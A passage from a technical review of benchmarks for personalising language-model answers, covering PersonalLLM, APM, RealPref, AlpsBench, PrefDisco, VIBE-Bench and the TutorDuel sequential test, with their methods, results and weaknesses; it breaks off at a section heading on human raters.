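*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) was designed to simulate any number of users with hidden preferences. Dong and colleagues took the eight simulated users described in the previous section from this benchmark. It uses 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing datasets, each answered by eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because all the answers are good, a user's choice among them should depend more on taste than on quality. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer.

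Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model. The linear score from the first section applies these weights to the reward models' scores instead of to ratings for named qualities such as brevity. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of positive numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how alike the users are. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, and when it is large, all users have similar weights and so similar tastes.

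Zollo and colleagues set α to 0.05 in their main experiments. The distribution's formula implies that a user's largest weight then averages between 0.70 and 0.84. A typical user's preferences thus come mostly from one reward model, and a thousand users form about ten clusters, which is the repetition problem described in the previous section.

The simulated users do disagree, however. The researchers compared 1,000 of them with a common alternative, persona prompting, in which a model judges answers as a described person would. A majority of the simulated users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the personas. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas.

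This comparison is somewhat unfair to persona prompting. There were only 500 personas, and a smaller group tends to have fewer distinct favourites. More importantly, a single reward model chose for all of them, and the persona descriptions may have had little effect on its scores. A capable chat model might have produced more varied choices.

Zollo and colleagues also found that their users generally liked educational content and disliked very formal answers, though to different degrees. Not all of them favoured long answers or bullet points. They disagreed more about answers to prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about answers to prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". A method tested on PersonalLLM therefore has to learn which prompts call for personalised answers, as well as what each user prefers.

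The researchers compared the simulated users' answers with the American public's on OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions. The score is one minus a measure of the distance between the two distributions of answers, so a perfect match scores 1. The simulated users scored 0.839 for the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original study. They also matched the opinions of 59 out of 60 demographic groups more closely than the four language models in the paper's comparison did.

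This is weak evidence that the users resemble real individuals. The score compares whole populations, and the same simulated population was compared with all 60 groups. A wide spread of opinions also seems to raise the score by itself. Ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored between 0.78 and 0.84 for every group, while the much more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users faithfully represent human behaviour. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that includes telling apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a computer to do that, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on real tasks. Results on PersonalLLM alone cannot show whether the same is true of it.

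One of the paper's experiments shows that hiding preferences from the method is not enough to ensure that a benchmark tests personalisation. The researchers gave a small chat model up to five examples of answers that the user had liked or disliked, and scored its answer to a new prompt. Examples of liked answers helped most, but the model also improved when the examples were the user's least favourite answers, falsely labelled as liked. Zollo and colleagues suggest this happened because even the disliked answers came from stronger models, so copying them raised general quality.

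In a second experiment, the new user's five examples came from unrelated prompts. The system searched a database of 10,000 other users for the 20 with the most similar tastes, and used answers those users had liked for similar prompts. This did slightly better than relying on the new user's own examples, which suggests that other users' data can help with cold start.

### APM: preferences that cannot be guessed

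PersonalLLM scores answers with reward models. Many other benchmarks use an AI judge to rate how well an answer suits a described user, and such a judge may reward answers that would please anyone. A model may also score well by guessing from stereotypes, for example that an anxious person wants a gentle answer. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) designed the benchmark in *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping) to rule out both problems.

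APM describes how a person writes with ten user attributes, such as enthusiastic, verbose, anxious or tech-savvy. It describes answers with ten response principles, such as persuasive, elaborate, casual or gentle. A user's attribute vector, a, contains 1 for each attribute the user shows, −1 for each whose opposite the user shows, and 0 for the rest. By default, each user has one active attribute. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's style, and two of these form the user's history.

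A table of numbers, C, converts attributes into preferences:

p = C × a

The result, p, is the user's preference vector over the ten principles. In the default version, C links each attribute to one principle, chosen at random, with a random sign. In one run, enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers and unenthusiastic users might prefer answers that avoid persuasion. In the next run, enthusiastic users might dislike casual answers instead. The method is given the list of principles but not C, the attributes or p. During training it can request the simulated users' scores for candidate answers, and it must learn from them which writing styles go with which preferences. It then applies this to new users, for whom it has only the history.

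The judge rates how strongly an answer shows each principle, without considering the user. The user's score for the answer is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the corresponding entry in p. If Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating of answer y on principle j, a user-blind model has an expected score of

Σ E[Cⱼᵢ × aᵢ × Jⱼ(y)] = Σ E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ × Jⱼ(y)] = 0

where the sum runs over all pairs of attributes and principles. The first step is valid because C is random and independent of everything else in the expression. The second follows because each entry of C is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero.

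For example, if a biased judge gives every answer 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness, a user who likes persuasion adds 9 to the model's total and a user who dislikes it subtracts 9. The two kinds of user are equally likely, so the bias cancels. By a similar argument, when two user-blind models compete, each wins exactly half the time if ties count as half a win.

The theorem describes an average over many random mappings, but any real experiment uses only a few. It also guarantees the zero point but not the accuracy of the scores above it. If the judge cannot distinguish persuasive answers from unpersuasive ones, a method that has correctly identified the user's taste will still score low.

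Spohn and colleagues tested the idea by generating answers to 100 prompts with Qwen-3.5-27B under several instructions. One told the model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. An AI judge rated the answers for quality and for personalisation, and it rated personalisation both with and without seeing a description of a user. The researchers also computed a score based on the APM principle, reversing each of the judge's ten ratings with probability one half before averaging them. A user-blind model should score 5.5.

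| Instruction to the model | General quality | Personalisation, no user described | Personalisation, user described | APM-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Act as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 | 5.48 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalisation rating from 1.90 to 8.89 when the judge had no description of the user, even though general quality fell. With a description, the rating still more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78, but stayed very low. The APM-style score barely changed.

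The main experiment compared three ways of using a user's history. Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and puts examples or summaries of what they liked into the prompt. Prompt optimisation converts the history into a learned signal that the language model receives along with the prompt. Routing trains a separate classifier to predict which principle matters most to the user and in which direction, then gives the language model an instruction such as "be persuasive". The routing oracle skips the prediction and uses the true principle.

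The table gives the win-loss ratio, which is the number of users for whom the personalised answer scored higher than the ordinary one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
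| Routing oracle | 1.64 | 2.88 |

On the larger model, routing won for about 64% of users, excluding ties, compared with 54% for retrieval and 74% for the oracle. The oracle's result measures how well the model follows a preference it is told, which is all that a test supplying the preference would measure. The 10-point gap between the oracle and routing shows how much performance is lost when the method has to find the preference itself. On the smaller model, the gap is only 4 points, mainly because that model makes less use of the right instruction.

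Longer histories narrowed the gap to the oracle. On Qwen, routing's average improvement over the ordinary answer rose from 0.76 points with one prompt in the history to 1.11 with two and 1.50 with four, compared with 1.93 for the oracle. The improvement from retrieval with summaries rose from 0.05 to 0.40, while the improvement from retrieval with examples hardly changed. Routing also needed many training users, and its improvement fell from 1.11 to 0.38 when their number dropped from 4,000 to 500.

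The number of possible preferences also matters. With only two attributes and two principles, routing's win-loss ratio was 4.61, close to the oracle's 5.22. A benchmark with so few dimensions would make finding the user's preference look nearly solved.

Even the full version of APM, with 5,000 training and test users, has only 20 types of user, because each user has one active attribute out of ten and each attribute has two directions. Users who write in the same style always have the same preferences, so a method never has to detect a user who departs from the pattern. Giving each user two active attributes raises the number of types to 180, and routing's ratio on Qwen then falls slightly, to 1.68.

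### How real preferences differ

Both benchmarks give each user one fixed set of weights, but people's preferences depend on context. PersonalLLM allows for this to some extent because its reward models take the prompt into account, so a user can favour a short answer to one prompt and a long answer to another. In APM, a user who likes persuasive answers likes them equally for a tax question and a poem, so a method that learned when a preference applies would not score any higher.

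Real preferences may not be linear either. Suppose three answers have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the user likes the middle one best. No weight on length can express this, because a positive weight favours the longest answer, a negative weight favours the shortest, and a weight of zero ties all three. Methods such as PAL, which score an answer by its distance from a user's ideal point, can represent this preference. Other preferences depend on combinations of features, as when a user welcomes detail only if the answer is well organised.

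Methods and benchmarks still commonly assume linear scores with Bradley-Terry choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for example, uses them to predict human judgements from features that a language model extracts from text. If a benchmark generates its users with the same formula that a method uses to infer their preferences, the method has an advantage that it would not have with people.

Chow and colleagues assume that any user's score is linear in the language model's internal features. These features are numerous enough to capture curves and combinations, so the assumption is far weaker than linearity in four named qualities. For general prompts, they trained the specialised models on weightings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but the test users were public reward models with no such weights. The system's 83% result is therefore some evidence that a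 linear blend can serve users whose preferences have a different form. Other benchmarks could test this too by including users with ideal points or context-dependent weights and reporting those users' results separately.

APM's random mapping creates a different problem by removing true regularities along with stereotypes. People who write brief messages may tend to prefer brief answers, and people who use technical terms correctly may need fewer explanations. Suppose past data show that 80% of people who write like a certain user are type 1 in the worked example. Starting from 80% instead of 50% is worth about three average comparisons, and if the user then chooses the first answer once, the probability rises to 93%. For the remaining 20%, the method needs extra evidence to overcome this starting point.

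In APM, a method can learn the arbitrary regularities of a particular run, but what a language model already knows about people is useless or misleading. This probably puts methods that rely on such knowledge at a disadvantage compared with a trained classifier, and may partly explain why retrieval did so poorly. A benchmark could measure the effect by running the same test twice, once with a random mapping and once with a mapping estimated from real people. The difference would show how much a method gains from prior knowledge, and its results for users who don't fit the usual pattern would show whether it can disregard that knowledge.

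## What the method is allowed to learn from

A benchmark that hides its users' preferences has to give the method some evidence to infer them from. This evidence can range from a plain statement of what the user wants to a record of what the user did. Statements make the inference easier, but people leave many of their preferences unstated, so a benchmark that supplies only statements leaves much of an assistant's work untested.

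| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves out | How noisy it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | The wish itself, sometimes with a reason | Whatever the user has not thought to mention | Low, though people overstate and change their minds |
| Written profile | Facts such as age, job and interests | How those facts bear on a particular answer | Low for the facts, high for preferences guessed from them |
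| The user's own texts | Style, vocabulary and subjects | What the user likes to read, as opposed to write | Moderate, because style varies with the occasion |
| Past conversations | Circumstances, reactions and hints | Whether the answers suited the user, unless they reacted | High, because most of the talk is irrelevant and some is fiction |
| Ratings and choices | Which of the available answers the user liked | Why they liked it | Moderate to high, especially when answers are close |
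| Behaviour | What the user did in a real situation | Motives, and the constraints on the decision | High |

### Preferences and profiles in long conversations

PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests whether a model still follows a preference that came up earlier in a long conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that PrefEval treats each preference in isolation from the rest of the person's life and marks free-form answers only as pass or fail.

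The RealPref benchmark has 100 invented users, each with ten preferences and three more that follow from those ten. In one example, a user prefers small guesthouses to chain hotels because she wants to meet local tennis players, and she later asks where to stay in Barcelona. The question gives no hint of the preference, so a model that ignores the history may well suggest a chain hotel.

The same preference can appear in the history in four forms. The user may state it directly, mention it in passing, or hint at it through metaphor, rhetorical questions or emotion. In the least explicit form, the user reports experiences over several sessions but never states the preference they imply. Each user's conversations fill only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the researchers mix in up to 245,000 tokens of unrelated chat. An AI judge rates the final answer from 1 to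 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness.

Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and as the chat grew longer. With 142,000 tokens of history, they fell further when most of the unrelated chat came between the preference and the question. The declines were clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, probably because the other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made little use of preferences under any condition.

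Part of the problem seems to be that models do not look for the preference. With 142,000 tokens of history, a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences improved the two GPT-5 models' answers about as much as worked examples or a search tool did. The search tool helped most only for two of the weaker models and for the longest histories. Interpreting the hints seems easier than finding them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, was given only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question, it picked the right answer about 96% of the time, even for implicit preferences.

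That 96% needs correcting, however, because the same model picked the right answer 56% of the time without seeing any conversation, when chance would give 25%. Guo and colleagues suspect that this is because the wrong options resemble each other. If a user dislikes seafood, for instance, the three wrong options all contain seafood, so the right one stands out. A model that scores 80% on such a test has closed only about 54% of the gap between the blind score and a perfect one. Asking whether a single option would suit the user largely removes this shortcut, since blind accuracy in that format was 55%, against a chance rate of 50%.

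PersonaMem also uses multiple-choice questions, so its accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the score the same model gets when it has no history. *Know Me, Respond to Me* introduced the benchmark, which has more than 180 simulated histories that reveal a user's profile gradually over many sessions. It tests whether a model can learn a user's traits, track changes in them, and respond suitably in new situations. The second version provides less direct evidence, because the earlier conversations only imply users' preferences. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses 5,000 multiple-choice items from this version, covering 200 personas.

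### Users' own texts and questions

*LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, was an early standard for personalisation and uses people's own writing. It has seven tasks, three in classification and four in text generation, and gives the model several items from each user's past. In one task, the model sees titles a researcher wrote before, then writes a title for another of the researcher's papers. The model scores well if its title shares many words with the real one.

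In *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.47 for word overlap on this task, while one with 32 billion scored 0.37. The larger model may have written worse titles, or it may have written good ones in different words. The task also rewards imitating the user, but someone who writes long, technical sentences may prefer to read short, plain ones.

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), by contrast, tests whether an answer covers what the user wanted to know. Its questions fall into three categories: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The method receives the new question and the user's earlier questions, more than 100 on average. It does not receive the narrative in which the user explained what they needed (*Pathways of Thoughts*, 2025). The benchmark turns this narrative into a list of points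 that a good answer should address, usually about five in the test set. An AI judge rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each point, and the score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Real people describe the needs in their own words, which few benchmarks offer. But a narrative may mention circumstances that no earlier question hints at, such as a relative visiting next week, so nobody knows what score a method could reach even if it used the history perfectly.

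*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four fairly small models. In its training method, GRASP, one copy of a model sees the list of points, and another learns to imitate the first copy's word choices without seeing the list. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with lists that belonged to other questions.

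| Model | No history | Ten retrieved past questions | GRASP | GRASP with mismatched lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Simply adding past questions to the prompt raised the scores of three of the four models by only 0.01 or 0.02. On lifestyle questions it lowered the scores of those same three, with Qwen3-4B falling from 0.59 to 0.53. Past questions show what someone is curious about, but many are unrelated to the current question and may distract the model.

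GRASP's gains are much larger, but they may not come from information about the individual user. A model trained on thousands of these lists could learn what people asking a certain kind of question generally want, which would help it with any user. The control does not rule this out, because a mismatched list belongs to a different question as well as a different person. Training the same model on the right lists without any user history would distinguish these explanations.

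### Real conversations

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that simulated conversations are too uniform and too explicit. They took 2,500 dialogues of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model extracted facts and preferences about each user, which the researchers call memories, and annotators checked them. The benchmark has four tasks: extracting memories from a dialogue, updating them after a new dialogue, finding the memory relevant to a question, and using the history in an answer.

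The gap between how well a model recovers stated and implied information depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the memories that users had stated directly but only 0.3% of those it had to infer. DeepSeek-v3.2 recovered 54% of the stated memories and 47% of the implied ones. But DeepSeek-v3.2 may have had an advantage, because it also wrote the first draft of the memories and judged the results.

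Real conversations also contain material that looks personal but is not. A middle-aged professional might once have played a student in a story, and an assistant that later helps with their CV should disregard that role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84% of such tests, GPT-5.2 66% and Gemini 3 Flash 30%. Xiao and colleagues also tested seven add-on memory systems, which store facts about the user for later use, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model. The best system raised correct use of personal facts from 41% to 72%. But all seven made the model worse at disregarding fiction, lowering its score from 26% to at most 22%, a decline that a benchmark testing only recall would have missed.

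AlpsBench's dialogues are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and reference answers, and the original users never judged the results. The reference answers also depend on the extracted memories being right, and extracting memories from real conversations is prone to error.

Even an accurate memory may not apply to the question at hand. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who wants technical terms when she is studying for a medical exam and plain language when she is ill herself. A history of her study sessions would support the wrong conclusion about how to talk to her in an emergency. CUPID (Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for preferences that depend on context. A test of such preferences needs histories that show the same user in several situations, so that the method can learn which past evidence to use.

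### Choices and recorded decisions

Ratings and choices are often inconsistent, and even a consistent choice can have more than one explanation. The forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* describes a 2025 experiment in which a user's past choices linked a value with a style, for example kindness with formal writing. The researchers then offered kindness in a casual style to see whether a model would follow the value or the style. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, although they could identify it when told which option embodied which value.

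The history fitted a user who likes formality as well as it fitted one who likes kindness, so the models were not exactly wrong. Following the value half the time would have been reasonable given that history, so following it only 30% of the time indicates a bias towards style. A benchmark that tests whether a method learns values should include some past choices in which the value and the style favour different responses.

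Recorded behaviour has the advantage that people acted for their own purposes, not for a study. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the public records of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. It reconstructs the decisions of 2,000 accounts, known as wallets, and sets two tasks. In the first, which has about 141,000 cases, a model predicts which side of a bet the wallet will finally hold, and with what confidence. In the second, which has about 1.5 million, it predicts whether the wallet's next trade will be a purchase or a sale, and how large.

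Without any history, GPT-5.4 was 53% accurate on both the final side and the direction of the next trade. With a written summary of the wallet's past behaviour, its accuracy rose to 73% on the final side and 69% on the next trade. A list of recent decisions was slightly less useful for the final side, at 71%, but more useful for the next trade, at 75%. Randomly chosen summaries did worse than relevant ones on both tasks, so the benefit did not come only from a longer prompt. However, four of the 66 combinations of model, task and form of evidence scored below the figure for no history.

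Some of the improvement in predicting trades probably comes from information about what traders hold rather than about their taste. Traders can only sell what they already hold, so their recent trades narrow down the next one regardless of their preferences. This would also explain why accuracy was higher for wallets that traded more often in each market. To separate the two effects, a benchmark could give the baseline the wallet's current holdings but nothing else about its past.

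Wallets also don't always correspond to individual people, since one person may control several, several people may share one, and software may run others. Yang and colleagues excluded data from after December 2025 because trading volume rose sharply then, perhaps because of automation. Even a perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not establish what kind of help they want. For example, a trader who habitually bets too much might be grateful for an assistant that argued against large bets.

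### When the history contains the answer

Suppose a user once wrote, "I prefer to regulate my emotions via reappraisal", meaning that they try to see a situation differently. If they later ask for help with a distressing event, a model can search their history for text about emotions and follow what it finds. A test built on such statements measures retrieval, and a method could do well on it without being able to infer preferences the user never stated.

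Researchers can detect this shortcut by running an ordinary search tool on the same data. In AlpsBench's retrieval task, the relevant memory is hidden among 1,000 others. Keyword search found it 21% of the time, a tool that compares meanings found it 49% of the time, and DeepSeek-v3.2 found it 95% of the time, so the task takes more than matching words. But the relevant memory is always among those supplied, so the model never has to infer anything they don't contain.

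*VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the user's past conversations and current need concern different subjects. It has 3,504 simulated users, each with two to four past conversations about work and hobbies. In the first task, the user describes a distressing event and the model has to offer support that suits their personality. The model must infer a personality trait from how the user talks about work, then match that trait to one of eight ways of managing emotions, based on psychological research into which kinds of people use which strategies. In the second task, the model has to infer the user's occupation and decide whether their hobbies reflect the type of interests that usually goes with it.

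The researchers measured close to zero similarity in meaning between the histories and either the questions or the right answers. The table shows each method's average accuracy, in per cent, over six models. The fine-tuned models were smaller than most of the others.

| What the method uses | Right strategy for the user | Do job and hobbies match? |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21 | 50 |
| Full history | 18 | 61 |
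| Passages retrieved by meaning | 23 | 56 |
| Summary of the history | 24 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning on other users' data | 18 | 84 |

On the first task, no method did better than always guessing the same strategy would. "Social support" is the right strategy for 883 of the 3,504 users, so recommending it to everyone would be right about 25% of the time. By the same counts, a method that knew each user's main trait and always chose the most common strategy for that trait would be right 52% of the time.

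The researchers then changed the task to find out where the fine-tuned models went wrong. When the history stated the preferred strategy outright, so that the models only had to retrieve it, they scored 100%. Without that statement they scored 18–19%. Telling them the user's personality raised this only to 21–22%, so inferring personality from the conversations was not the main difficulty. Training them on worked reasoning that spelled out which strategies go with which traits raised accuracy by 44 points, so they could apply these links but had not discovered them from examples.

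Jiang and colleagues also conclude that more history does not necessarily help, since the full history gave 18% and no history gave 21%. This evidence is weaker because the test set has only 128 users, and the difference amounts to four of them.

A more basic problem is that the links may not be preferences. For every user whose main trait is high neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, the correct strategy is either avoidance or suppression. Such people may often cope in these ways without wanting an assistant to recommend them. Jiang and colleagues describe the links as weak starting assumptions for when nothing better is known about a user, and warn that they should not override what the user says. APM poses a similar inference problem without relying on any claim about psychology, because its links between writing style and preference are random.

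### Why a fixed log cannot test a system that asks

When a system has little evidence about a user's preferences, it can ask the user questions. To test those questions, a benchmark needs a person or a simulated user who can answer them. A log of past conversations is not enough, because it contains answers only to the questions that were asked at the time. If a system can ask any three of 20 questions, in any order, there are 6,840 possible sequences, and each user's log contains at most a few of them. Scoring a system only where its questions match the log would favour systems that behave like the one that produced the log.

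PrefDisco supplies simulated users but no history, so every conversation is a cold start. Li and colleagues built it by taking problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning, and pairing each with ten of their 100 personas. For each pair, a language model chose which qualities of an answer matter to that user on that problem, what the user wants for each quality, and how much each counts. The model under test can ask questions for up to five turns before it answers. The simulated user replies truthfully but volunteers nothing. An AI judge then rates the answer on each relevant quality, and the weighted average of these ratings is the alignment score.

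Each model answers under three conditions: without any information about the user, after asking questions, and with the full list of preferences. The last condition is the oracle. The main result places the model's score after asking on a scale between the other two:

normalised score = 100 × (after asking − no information) / (oracle − no information)

For example, if a model's alignment score is 3.0 without information, 3.4 after asking and 4.0 with the full list, its normalised score is 40. A score of zero means asking did not improve alignment, and a negative score means the user would have been better off with the generic answer.

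Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%). Most positive scores were low, and none was above about 40. The models had five turns but asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average.

The size of a negative score can mislead, because the formula divides by the benefit of knowing the preferences. If the full list raises alignment only from 4.0 to 4.2, and asking lowers it to 3.9, the normalised score is −50, even though alignment fell by only 0.1. The raw scores should therefore appear alongside the normalised ones.

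Models that asked more questions tended to have better alignment, with a correlation of 0.45, but the extra questions may not have been the cause. When models had to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved alignment on social reasoning but worsened it in mathematics and science.

Personalisation also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking about them. Two thirds of the loss occurred even when the model already had the user's preferences. Li and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics has tied models to particular lines of reasoning, which don't work when a user needs a different approach, such as a solution without calculus. A benchmark that scored only alignment would count some wrong answers as successes.

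## Learning by asking over many short sessions

In PrefDisco, a model can't carry over what it learns by asking one person to the next. An assistant with many users could do better by using early users' choices to predict what later users will want. To test this, a benchmark needs users who arrive in sequence.

### How the sequential test works

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) sets out such a test. Users arrive one after another, each ask a short series of questions, and do not return. For every question, the system picks two answers from a small menu, and the user chooses between them. The system starts with no preference data. It learns about the current user from that user's choices so far, and about people in general from completed sessions.

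The sequential test measures how good a system's answers are while it is still learning a person's preferences, which a fixed dataset leaves out. A method that receives 20 past choices from a dataset isn't scored on the answers behind those choices. In the sequential test, the system learns by showing answers to somebody who wants help, so a bad guess leaves that person with a poor answer.

It also measures cold start, both for each new user and for the system as a whole, which has no earlier users to learn from at first. If the system is applying what it learned from earlier users, it should need less feedback from each later one. Researchers can isolate this transfer by comparing the system with a copy that is reset between users. A fixed dataset of many users can also test transfer, but it gives every method the same evidence. Here, a system that shows early users uninformative pairs has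 less evidence to use with later ones.

### Strong regret and its floor

The test scores every answer the system shows. The strong regret for one question is the total amount by which the two displayed answers fall short of the best answer on the menu:

strong regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

where U is the answer's value to this user. Suppose the menu has three answers, worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

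| Pair shown | Strong regret |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The system has to show two different answers, so even perfect knowledge of the user leaves a regret of 0.2. This is the floor. Random pairs average 0.47, which is 0.27 above it. A policy (a rule for choosing pairs) that averages 0.35 is 0.15 above the floor, and therefore removes about 44% of the excess:

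share removed = (random − policy) / (random − floor) = (0.467 − 0.35) / (0.467 − 0.2) ≈ 44%

Without subtracting the floor, the same policy would score 25%, and a perfect one would score only 57%.

Strong regret assumes the user relies equally on both answers. Showing the best answer beside the worst gives a regret of 0.5, slightly worse than random. This score is reasonable if reading a bad answer wastes time or causes confusion, but it overstates the loss for a user who glances at the bad answer and moves on.

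### TutorDuel

Puech and colleagues built TutorDuel, a benchmark that runs this test on tutoring. It offers six teaching styles: rigorous proof, worked examples, Socratic questioning, intuition and analogy, a concise cheat sheet, and patient step-by-step coaching. Each student asks 24 questions on four topics, with equal numbers about definitions, calculations and why something is true. Every question ends with a remark about the student's situation, such as "I need a line I can quote in an exam."

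A language model answered each question in all six styles. Another model, gpt-6-luna, played the students from written profiles. One profile describes an adult returning to study who struggles with new vocabulary and wants a picture before the formula. For every student and question, gpt-6-luna compared all 15 pairs of answers, choosing 16 times per pair with the order and labels varied. These choices give the probability that the student picks either answer in a pair, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the probabilities give each answer's value.

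TutorDuel solves the problem with fixed logs described in the previous section by judging every pair in advance, so a judgment is available for any pair a system shows. This took 126,000 comparisons for each group of 350 students, but it lets other researchers rerun the experiments without calling a language model, and every method is tested on the same students, questions and random draws.

The researchers developed their method, CODuel, on eight student profiles, then tested it on new topics with three groups of new students. The first group has eight new hand-written profiles, each appearing about 44 times. The second, Composite, has 350 students with different combinations of seven traits, such as preferred length and tone. The third, Quirky, adds two quirks to each student, such as a dislike of numbered lists.

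CODuel describes a student with seven weights. Six show how much the student likes each teaching style, and the seventh shows how closely the student's choices follow another model's estimate of which styles suit the question. After each session, CODuel re-estimates how these weights vary across students and uses the result as its starting belief about the next student. It then updates that belief after every choice. A safeguard called an evidence gate lets CODuel use this shared information only if the information has predicted past students' choices better than learning about each student alone.

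The table shows the percentage of random pairs' excess regret that each policy removed.

| Policy | Eight new profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone, chosen on the development students | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| One ranking of styles, learned from all students together | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| CODuel without transfer between students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
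| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best two styles for each student, chosen in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Per-user oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

From the first question, the per-user oracle uses the weights that would have given that student the least regret. CODuel achieves a little over half the oracle's score. The need to learn the student's preferences doesn't explain the whole gap, because the oracle's weights are fitted to the same 24 questions on which it is scored. A system given accurate information about the student's preferences, but not fitted to those questions, would probably score lower than the oracle.

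The scale uses random pairs as its baseline, so a high score does not come from personalisation alone. On Composite and Quirky, a single ranking of styles for everyone removed about a third of the excess regret, and personalisation gained CODuel another 12 points. With the eight new profiles, whose tastes differ more, personalisation gained it 31 points over a single ranking.

### Whether later students benefit

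Transfer lowered excess regret. Without it, excess regret stayed between 4.6 and 4.8 per student from the first quarter of arrivals to the last. With it, excess regret was 3.9–4.1 in the first quarter and fell to 3.2–3.5 in the last. On the benchmark's scale, CODuel's score rose from roughly 40% to roughly 50%.

Transfer helps more when users fall into a few distinct types. Puech and colleagues also ran CODuel in a numerical simulator, where each user is a list of weights. With two types of user, transfer removed 76–85% of the excess regret that remained without it. With eight types it removed 33–64%, and with a continuous spread of tastes, 24–28%. A benchmark with few types of user will therefore make transfer look more useful than it would be among people who do not fall into neat groups.

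Transfer can also do harm if a system wrongly assumes that a new user resembles earlier ones. To test this, the researchers shuffled the style labels separately for each student. A taste for proofs might become a taste for cheat sheets in one student and for analogies in another, so early students revealed nothing about which styles later ones would like. CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of that of the version without transfer.

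It did equally well in the simulator when users shared no structure. Removing the evidence gate in that setting raised excess regret by 13%, and the competing methods that share information across users did 48–207% worse than learning about each user alone. Removing the gate made no clear difference on the shuffled students, which were a weaker test of it, so the evidence that the gate prevents harm comes from the simulator.

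Another comparison shows that the test needs new students as well as new questions, because new questions alone can miss a difference between systems. A reference system was given the tastes of the eight development profiles and only had to identify which one it was talking to. On new topics with those same profiles, it scored 54%, the same as CODuel. With new students, it fell to 23–33%, while CODuel scored 44–48%.

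The averages hide large differences between students. CODuel removed 61% of the excess regret for a humanities graduate who likes to be questioned, but only 29% for a student retaking a failed course. The reported average of 48% also depends on which profiles the researchers happened to write, because the 350 sessions in that group come from just eight profiles. Resampling the profiles gives a range of 40% to 55%.

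Choosing pairs for the information they would provide brought little benefit. CODuel looks one step ahead and may show a worse pair now if the student's choice would improve later pairs. Compared with always showing the two answers that currently look best, this reduced excess regret slightly for the eight new profiles, increased it slightly on Composite and made no clear difference on Quirky. Two standard exploration rules, which try options partly because their value is uncertain, raised excess regret by 13% and 22% on the development students. When every displayed answer counts towards regret, showing one mainly to learn from it adds to that regret, and a choice between two promising answers is informative anyway.

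### The check against two human raters

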